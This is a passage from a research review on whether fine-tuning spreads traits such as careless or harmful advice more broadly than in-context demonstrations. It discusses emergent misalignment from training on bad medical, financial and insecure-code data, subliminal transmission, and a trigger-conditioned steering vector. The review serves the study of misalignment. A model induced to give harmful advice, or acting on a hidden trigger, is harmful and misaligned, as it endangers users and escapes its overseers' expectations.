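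Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found the effect in three language models with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning. Plain gradient descent on small batches reached a loss about as low as Adam's but did not transmit the trait. They attribute this failure to a few LoRA weights with very large gradients, which obscure a weak but consistent signal. Adam limits the influence of these weights by giving each weight its own step size.

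*Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a LessWrong post, disputes the LoRA claim. Its experiments found transfer at every rank and with full fine-tuning, given enough data and a learning rate suited to the rank. Higher ranks and full fine-tuning needed much more data. This is a good reply, because a failure to find transfer at one setting doesn't show that it is impossible at others. On optimizers, Blank and colleagues mention concurrent work in which plain gradient descent succeeded after tuning, though they couldn't replicate it.

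The theorem assumes ordinary gradient descent, so its guarantee doesn't cover Adam, the optimizer that works best in practice. At first, Adam follows little more than the signs of the gradient. Suppose the owl score has the gradient (1, −2) and the number score has the gradient (3, 1). Their dot product is 3 − 2 = 1, so an ordinary step that raises the number score also raises the owl score. Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1), which lowers the owl score because 1 − 2 = −1.

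These disputes make subliminal learning a fragile example of what training can do, but they aren't evidence that training and prompting are more alike, since prompting doesn't involve choosing a rank, learning rate or optimizer.

### Thousands of examples against sixteen

The published rates for emergent misalignment are weak evidence about whether training spreads a trait further than prompting does. Training used hundreds of times as many examples as most of the prompts did, so the trait it taught was probably stronger. Afonin and colleagues give rates only for questions outside the taught domain, so we can't calculate breadth from their results.

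Adding more demonstrations won't necessarily make their effect as strong as that of training. Using examples of financial advice, Liu and colleagues found that the effect in Gemini was largest with two to eight examples. It was smaller in longer prompts because the model refused more often.

The models differ too. Prompting has worked best on Gemini and Grok, whose weights are not public, while much fine-tuning research uses smaller open models. Liu and colleagues tried demonstrations on open Qwen and Mistral models and found no consistent effect, even with 128 examples. Most of the models refused or became incoherent instead of copying the reckless answers. If these models never learned the trait in the taught domain, their low rates of reckless answers to other questions don't show that demonstrations generalize narrowly.

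The choice of judge can make an even larger difference. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) graded the same 547,156 answers twice. They graded 25.4% as unsafe using detailed safety rules for each topic, but only 4.3% using the rubric of Betley and colleagues, which Afonin and colleagues also used. Nearly all the disagreements were answers graded unsafe under the detailed rules but not under the rubric.

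The scoring rubric affects how training and prompting appear to compare. Under Betley and colleagues' rubric, Gemini 3 Pro reached 21% on unrelated questions after sixteen demonstrations, while models trained on bad medical advice reached at most 25% on medical questions and 17.5% on home repairs. The gap looks much larger if the 21% is compared with results under the detailed rules, by which some fine-tuned models gave unsafe answers to up to 98% of questions. The models and questions differed, so the results under the shared rubric don't show that prompting spreads a trait further than training, but they do undermine the impression that training obviously spreads it further.

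Demonstrations and training could produce misaligned behavior at equal rates under the same judge but differ in the kind they produce. For example, one might produce mostly reckless advice and the other mostly deception. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misaligned behavior in eight open models, using 13 training sets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently.

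### A line that relates the two rates

Mukherjee and colleagues found a pattern that could help separate a trait's breadth from its strength. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights on unsafe advice or on flattery, using 2,048 examples in the standard setup. They varied the learning rate and other settings to produce models in which the trait ranged from very weak to very strong. They then compared how often the trait appeared in the taught domain and in another domain.

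For each pair of domains, the results fell close to a straight line after a *probit* transformation. This converts a rate into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The line is

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{taught}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the transformation, $\alpha$ sets the height of the line and $\beta$ its slope. From medical advice to home repairs, the line explained 97% of the variation across all five models. Flattery spread almost completely, with nearly equal rates in the two domains.

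Two models can lie on the same line and still have different breadths. Take an invented line with $\alpha=-0.5$ and $\beta=0.7$:

| Rate in taught domain | Rate in other domain | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 0.99 |
| 20% | 13.8% | 0.69 |
| 60% | 37.3% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 65.4% | 0.73 |

Comparing each method with the line is safer than comparing two ratios at different strengths. If demonstrations produced the 20% in the second row and fine-tuning produced the 90% in the fourth, fine-tuning would appear slightly broader. But if fine-tuning were stopped early, at 20%, it would have the same breadth as the demonstrations.

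A researcher could fine-tune one model on careless financial advice at many learning rates and plot its line. They could then give the original model between 2 and 32 of the same examples as demonstrations and plot the resulting rates on the same graph, using the same questions and judge. If the demonstrations gave 20% on financial questions and about 14% on medical ones, the result would fall on the invented line, and the two methods would generalize equally. If the rates were 20% and 5%, the demonstrations would spread carelessness less than training of equal strength.

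The line should be fitted to the same model whose answers it predicts. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted one model's rate of unsafe answers from a line fitted to the other four models, the typical error was about 10 percentage points, which would be too large to distinguish 14% from 5%.

They have already used matching by strength to compare two ways of fine-tuning. They trained either the first three layers of a model or the last three, and paired runs whose rates in the taught domain were within two points of each other. Across all pairs, training the last layers instead of the first lowered the rate in other domains by a median of 2 points. Where the taught rate was at least 50%, the drop was 28 points. By contrast, LoRA and *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights during training, hardly changed the slope of the line.

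So even at equal strength, how broadly fine-tuning generalizes depends on which layers the researcher trains. A fair comparison with prompting has to specify those layers, and full fine-tuning is the natural choice for testing whether prompting acts like ordinary training.

No one appears to have published such a comparison of demonstrations and fine-tuning for a trait. Mukherjee and colleagues studied fine-tuning and direct changes to activations, but not prompts. Confavreux and colleagues compared prompting and training at equal accuracy, but their task was sorting pairs of numbers. Hunter and colleagues used both methods on traits, but measured spread between traits, not between domains.

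The main practical obstacle is finding a model that picks up the trait from demonstrations often enough to measure and that researchers can fine-tune at many settings. The open models in these studies are easy to fine-tune but tend to resist harmful demonstrations. A harmless trait, such as flattery or a manner of speech, might avoid this problem because models are less likely to refuse.

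## What prompts and training change inside the model

A comparison at equal strength would show whether training spreads a trait further than demonstrations do, but it wouldn't explain why. Measurements of activations suggest a possible reason. Fine-tuning changes a model's activations in much the same way for every input, while the effect of demonstrations seems to depend more on the query.

### What all inputs have in common

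Gröger and colleagues compared a model's activations before and after it learned something, from a prompt or from training. Write $h_{\text{base}}(x)$ and $h_{\text{adapted}}(x)$ for the activations at one layer for the input $x$. They split the change into two parts:

$$\Delta(x)=h_{\text{adapted}}(x)-h_{\text{base}}(x)=\bar\Delta+\tilde\Delta(x).$$

The *shared component* $\bar\Delta$ is the average change over all inputs. The *input-specific component* $\tilde\Delta(x)$ is whatever remains for a particular input. Since the remainders average to zero, the squared lengths add up:

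$$\text{average of }\lVert\Delta(x)\rVert^2=\lVert\bar\Delta\rVert^2+\text{average of }\lVert\tilde\Delta(x)\rVert^2.$$

Suppose training changes the activation for a savings question by (2, 1) and the activation for a scuba question by (2, −1). The shared component is (2, 0), and the input-specific components are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The average squared length of the changes is 5, and the shared component accounts for 4 of it, or 80%.

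For LoRA, the same split is possible at each weight matrix. If $z(x)$ is the vector that the matrix multiplies and $\mu$ is its average over inputs, the trained addition $\Delta W$ contributes

$$\Delta W z(x)=\Delta W\mu+\Delta W\big(z(x)-\mu\big).$$

The first term is the same for every input. It is large when the activations for different inputs have a lot in common, as they do in language models. Even for a LoRA with random weights, the change for each input had an average cosine of 0.66 with the shared component, compared with 0.84 for LoRAs trained on various behaviors. Much of the similarity therefore comes from the activations themselves rather than from LoRA training.

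Better evidence comes from two tests by Gröger and colleagues. In one, they replaced LoRA's contribution at every matrix with the shared component alone. In the other, they subtracted the shared component and left the rest. They ran both tests for 18 models and 26 benchmarks, including four traits: answering in French, in bullet points, as a pirate, and as a grumpy critic. On the traits, the shared component alone kept 88% of LoRA's gain over the original model, while LoRA without it kept 33%. On 17 question-answering and classification tasks, the figures were 85% and 61%.

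LoRA's low rank doesn't seem to be the cause. When Gröger and colleagues trained the same matrices without the rank limit, the shared component alone kept 69% of the gain on traits, and the remainder alone kept 26%. They could not run these tests on full fine-tuning, but its changes on the tasks had almost the same structure, with the shared component accounting for 81% of the average squared length, compared with 83% for LoRA.

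They also trained a *shift adapter*, which can learn only a constant shift: one vector per layer, the same for every input. On the 17 tasks, it reached 74.6% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original model. A constant shift is therefore enough for much of what people use fine-tuning for.

None of this measures breadth, and a large shared component can occur even when the change spreads little. For example, if half the questions are financial and half are medical, and training raises the score for carelessness by 1 on the financial questions and 0.2 on the medical ones, the shared component is the average, 0.6. Its square is 0.36, which is 69% of the average squared change of 0.52. That share is close to the 71% that Gröger and colleagues found for LoRA on behaviors, but breadth in this example is only 0.2.

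### Traces of training in unrelated text

How broadly the training generalizes depends on whether the shift also appears on text unrelated to the training data. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, tested this in Gemma 3 12B. They trained a LoRA on one layer to make the model always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, in various invented scenarios. They then recorded the vectors that the LoRA added on a training example and on a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these vectors lay along a single line.

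The trained models could also describe themselves as risk-seeking or cautious, although the training data never labeled the options. A single vector trained from scratch had the same effect. For the cautious model, the words most closely associated with LoRA's vector included "cautious" and "lowering". One weakness is that the researchers ignored the sign of the cosines. Cosines also don't measure length, so LoRA's vector could have been much longer on the training example than on the battle.

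In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues examined a wider range of models, 33 in total, each narrowly fine-tuned. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. When they scaled up this average difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text like its fine-tuning data. For example, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice began to recommend high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

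An AI agent using the traces worked out the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many exchanges. But the traces reveal the subject of the training as well as the trait. The shift in the financial model pointed toward both stocks and recklessness, and talk of stocks doesn't count as generalization under the rules of Domingues and colleagues.

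Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about the same topic, the model can lower its loss by always favoring that topic. They tested this on three models trained on documents containing false facts. In each model, they replaced the activations along the shift's direction with those of the original model. All three got worse at predicting their training documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary web text.

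Mixing web text into the training data weakened the traces, even at one web text for every ten training documents. With two web texts per document, steering with the difference had almost no effect. This also made one of the models noticeably worse at learning the false facts. We would expect this result if a constant shift is an easy solution only while nothing in the training data penalizes it.

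### Four demonstrations against LoRA

Gröger and colleagues also ran the keep and remove tests on demonstrations, in the same 18 models. For each trait, the prompt contained four questions with answers that the model had written in the desired style under a system prompt. They also trained a LoRA on 160 such answers. They averaged the change that the demonstrations caused at the last token of each of 40 other questions to estimate the demonstrations' shared component. They then either deleted the demonstrations and added this average, or kept the demonstrations and subtracted it.

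They repeated the comparison on three transformations, which are simple rules such as copying the input or returning its last word. Gains are improvements in score over the original model without demonstrations:

| | Traits, demonstrations | Traits, LoRA | Transformations, demonstrations | Transformations, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gain | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Kept by the shared component alone | 64% | 87% | 46% | 89% |
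| Kept without the shared component | −25% | 43% | −2% | 62% |

The shared component carried less of the effect of demonstrations than of the effect of LoRA. This difference is uncertain for traits, because the 95% interval for demonstrations (47% to 92%) includes the whole interval for LoRA (82% to 91%). Chance is a less likely explanation given the results for individual models. Demonstrations produced a gain of at least 0.2 on traits in 11 models, and in nine of them the shared component kept a smaller fraction of that gain than of the gain from LoRA. The difference is clearer for transformations, where the intervals are far apart.

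The last row of the table shows that demonstrations also need a shift common to all queries, so it is too simple to say that training applies one shift to everything while a prompt acts only query by query. Without their shared component, the demonstrations gave worse results on traits than no demonstrations at all. Some of this damage was not specific to removing the shared component, since subtracting a random vector of the same length left only 15% of the gain. The contrast was clearer on four standard tasks, where demonstrations kept 39% of their gain without the shared component and 80% when Gröger and colleagues subtracted a random vector instead.

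The shifts themselves were different. On traits, the median cosine between the shared components of the demonstration and LoRA shifts did not exceed 0.04 at any depth. The resulting changes in activations were more alike in later layers, reaching a cosine of 0.43 near the end of the network. Gröger and colleagues conclude that in-context learning produces similar behavior in a different and more input-dependent way.

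The near-zero cosines probably overstate the difference between the two methods. For LoRA, the shared component is what each layer adds, but for demonstrations it is the total change accumulated by that layer. The two could point in different directions even if the methods did similar things. The same mismatch puts demonstrations at a disadvantage in the keep test, because adding the accumulated change at every layer counts the earlier layers' contributions repeatedly. The researchers tried three overall scales to compensate.

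LoRA also learned from 40 times as many examples and gained almost twice as much on traits, so the two methods weren't compared at equal strength. More demonstrations might not change the result, though, since on the standard tasks the shared component kept 42% of the gain with four demonstrations and 41% with 16.

Scoring is another difficulty. For the pirate and grumpy critic traits, Gröger and colleagues scored an answer by how many words it had in common with the model's own answer under the system prompt. A model trained on such answers picks up their phrasing, while a prompted model may write a good pirate answer in other words. In four models, 87% to 99% of the prompted answers contained typical pirate words, about as many as after training, but the prompted answers often scored lower. With only the shared component, the demonstrations scored below the original model on both traits,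 which lowers the 64% in the table.

The main gap in the evidence on breadth is that training, demonstrations and tests all used questions from the same general collection. The experiments did not test, for example, whether a model that learned to talk like a pirate about money would also do so when asked about medicine.

### Broad and narrow solutions

If fine-tuning on bad medical advice tends to produce a generally harmful model, one possibility is that the model can't learn to be harmful about medicine alone. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, showed that it can. They trained on bad medical advice and added a penalty for changing the model's answers in other domains:

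$$L=L_{\text{medical}}+\lambda\,D_{\text{other}}.$$

$L_{\text{medical}}$ is the usual loss on the bad advice. $D_{\text{other}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original model's on similar questions about non-medical subjects. $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes this movement.

In early experiments for the project, a model given ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples answered about 60% of medical questions badly and gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. If both rates started near zero, breadth was about two thirds. With a large enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to the general questions, so breadth was zero. The model trained with the penalty was at least as bad at medicine, so weak learning can't explain the difference.

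Without the penalty, training tends to produce the broad solution. Soligo and colleagues report that this solution has a lower loss on the training data and needs smaller weight changes than the narrow one. The narrow model's loss also rose faster when they added random noise to the learned weights. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became broadly misaligned.

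It may seem odd that a generally harmful model would be better at predicting bad medical advice than a specialist in it. One possible reason is that a specialist must first recognize a question as medical, and the loss punishes rare mistakes heavily. Suppose that the broad model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.8, for a loss of $-\ln 0.8$, or 0.22. The narrow model gives it 0.9 on nine questions out of ten, but takes the tenth (about jaw pain, say) for a dental question and gives it 0.05. The narrow model's average probability is slightly higher, 0.815, but its average loss is

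$$0.9\times(-\ln 0.9)+0.1\times(-\ln 0.05)\approx 0.39.$$

Models are good at recognizing medical questions, so such mistakes may be too rare to matter. The comparison is also somewhat biased against the narrow solution, because Soligo and colleagues found it with a penalty that pulls the model away from the lowest training loss. A better narrow solution might exist. When they removed the penalty, the model returned to broad misalignment, which is stronger evidence because it shows where training goes from a narrow starting point.

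Training can also produce a narrow model without a penalty. The same early experiments produced some by training for many passes on very few examples, about four for a rank-one LoRA. These models gave bad medical advice much less often, so they may be narrow partly because the training had a weaker effect.

Zhang and colleagues searched for narrower solutions by varying only the learning rate schedule. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice and looked for a run with both a lower loss and better behavior on other subjects. With 200 or more test questions, no such run scored more than about four points better out of 100. The search was limited because every run used LoRA, the same model and the same data, but the result agrees with the finding that ordinary training doesn't easily produce a narrow solution.

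### A constant shift can have a narrow effect

A constant shift can produce either the broad or the narrow solution, so the narrow one doesn't require an input-specific component. Soligo and colleagues trained only a single vector, which was added to the activations for every input. Training it without a penalty made the model broadly misaligned, while training it with a penalty made the model harmful only about medicine.

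A constant vector can do this because later layers respond to it differently depending on the input. Take a unit in a later layer that computes

$$\text{carelessness}=\max(0,\;m+c-1),$$

where $m$ is 1 for a medical question and 0 for any other, and $c$ is the constant shift. Before training, $c$ is 0 and the unit gives 0 for every question. A shift of 0.8 gives 0.8 for medical questions and still 0 for all others. The condition "if medical" was already in the model, and the shift only brought it into play.

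If the shift doubles to 1.6, the unit gives 1.6 for medical questions and 0.6 for the rest. Soligo and colleagues saw something similar in the early experiments behind their paper. With a weaker penalty, a model could appear to have no general misalignment until the researchers scaled up the learned change. A stronger penalty gave solutions that stayed narrow when scaled.

Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a vector to make Gemma choose risky options when a certain trigger was in the prompt and safe options otherwise. The vector was the same with and without the trigger, yet the model made the intended choice almost every time on new examples of the same kind. They suggest that the vector changes the last token's query vectors so that it attends to the trigger. On this account, attention adds a push toward risk only when the trigger is in the prompt. When they restored the original query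 vectors in all layers, the trigger stopped working.

A shift can also have no useful effect outside its own task. Gröger and colleagues found that each shift adapter raised accuracy by 12.4 points on its own task, but when they tested it on the other 16 tasks, average accuracy changed by −0.4 points, the same as with a random vector. Tasks with right answers differ from traits, but this result shows that changing the activations for every input doesn't necessarily change every answer in the same way.

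The effects of harmful fine-tuning are also uneven. Li, Dai and colleagues found that it produces less harm on questions further from the training data. They also added random tokens to the ends of eight standard questions, which left the meaning almost unchanged. The harmfulness scores for the same question varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. A shift that acted equally on every input could produce such differences only if the rest of the network contributed much of the variation.

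They also question whether different training sets produce the same shift. In Olmo 3.1, the directions they extracted from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions had a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised it to 15.3%. Soligo and colleagues' finding that different fine-tunes converge on one direction may hold only for training sets with a similar format.

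Zhang and colleagues examined how training changes the activations for different questions. The changes for test questions could mostly be reconstructed from those for training questions, with cosine similarities of 0.7 to 0.9. The match was closer for test questions whose activations were already similar to those of the training questions before training. A curve fitted to this initial similarity explained 84% of the variation in the match in a middle layer, but only 26% in the last layer. The change is thus partly common to all questions and partly dependent on their similarity, as a kernel would predict.

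The effects of fine-tuning can stay fairly narrow even without any penalty. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four models on harmless answers about choosing farm animals by sex. The models then gave misaligned answers to 29% to 51% of questions about gender equality among people, up from at most 3.4%. But they gave misaligned answers to no more than 9% of questions about privacy, and no more than 2% of their answers on a standard test for emergent misalignment were misaligned.

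The researchers had written the gender questions to resemble the training questions, and the two sets produced similar activations in the original models. In a parallel experiment, models trained on harmless advice to keep or share research data gave misaligned answers to 12% to 31% of questions about users' private data. Rewording these questions weakened the effect but didn't remove it. The training data contained no harmful answers, so little in it would have made the models harmful in general. The result shows that fine-tuning doesn't always affect all of a model's behavior, but it is weaker evidence about how far an openly harmful trait will spread.

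### Why a trained trait might spread further

Together, these findings suggest an explanation, although no one has tested all of it in one experiment. Suppose a model trains on thousands of careless answers about money. A shift toward carelessness lowers the loss on all of them. The same shift also affects answers to questions about painkillers and diving, because the activations for those questions have much in common with those for financial questions. The training data contain no such questions, so answering them carelessly does not raise the loss. Adding a condition such as "only if the question is about money" would not help training and might hinder it, so the model tends to learn the shift without the condition.

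With demonstrations, the model computes the effect anew for each query, as it does with token-patches. Attention can weight the careless examples heavily when the question is about savings and lightly when it is about diving. The model already learned in pretraining to pick out the relevant parts of a prompt, so it doesn't have to learn from the sixteen examples when the effect should apply. That would make the effect of demonstrations narrower on average, but not always. The model may treat the examples as relevant to every question, and tests by Gröger and colleagues indicate that much of the effect is common to all queries. Gemini 3 Pro could be an example, since it gave misaligned answers to a fifth of unrelated questions after sixteen demonstrations.

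This account is compatible with implicit gradient descent but doesn't require it. A gradient step on a small internal model can also have a large effect common to all queries if the kernel gives them similar weight. The difference between prompting and fine-tuning would then be that the fine-tuning kernel is less sensitive to the subject of the question.

Results from mixed training data are the hardest to reconcile with this explanation. If a model learns a broad trait only because nothing in training rewards making it conditional, then adding careful answers on other subjects should make the trait narrow. In early experiments by Soligo and colleagues, models still became broadly misaligned when only one sixth of the data was bad medical advice and the rest was good advice in other domains. To remove the general misalignment, they had to dilute the bad advice with twelve times as much good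 advice, and then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. Bakman and colleagues, by contrast, largely eliminated the spread to gender, privacy or safety questions by adding good answers from the affected domain. So the reward for making a trait conditional has to outweigh the advantage of the simpler solution, and the size of that advantage seems to vary with the trait.

Some of the evidence may also be less stable than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* found that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but this was mostly due to differences in answer length. The paper reports only limited evidence so far for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment.

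Li, Dai and colleagues' comparison of training with demonstrations also leaves open whether demonstrations generalize further. Models trained on insecure code gave less harmful answers the further a question was from the training data (average correlation −0.75). After eight harmful demonstrations, answers became more harmful with distance (average correlation 0.43). But the researchers measured distance from the insecure code, while the demonstrations answered everyday questions, so questions far from the code may have been closer to the demonstrations.

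A direct test would train one model on careless financial advice and estimate the part of the resulting change that is shared across unrelated questions. If this common shift makes the trait broad, removing it should reduce carelessness about medicine and diving more than carelessness about money. If the unrelated carelessness remained, or if both fell by the same proportion, the shift would not explain the trait's breadth. The evidence against the explanation would be even stronger if a model given demonstrations and a fine-tuned model, matched for carelessness about money, were equally careless about everything else.
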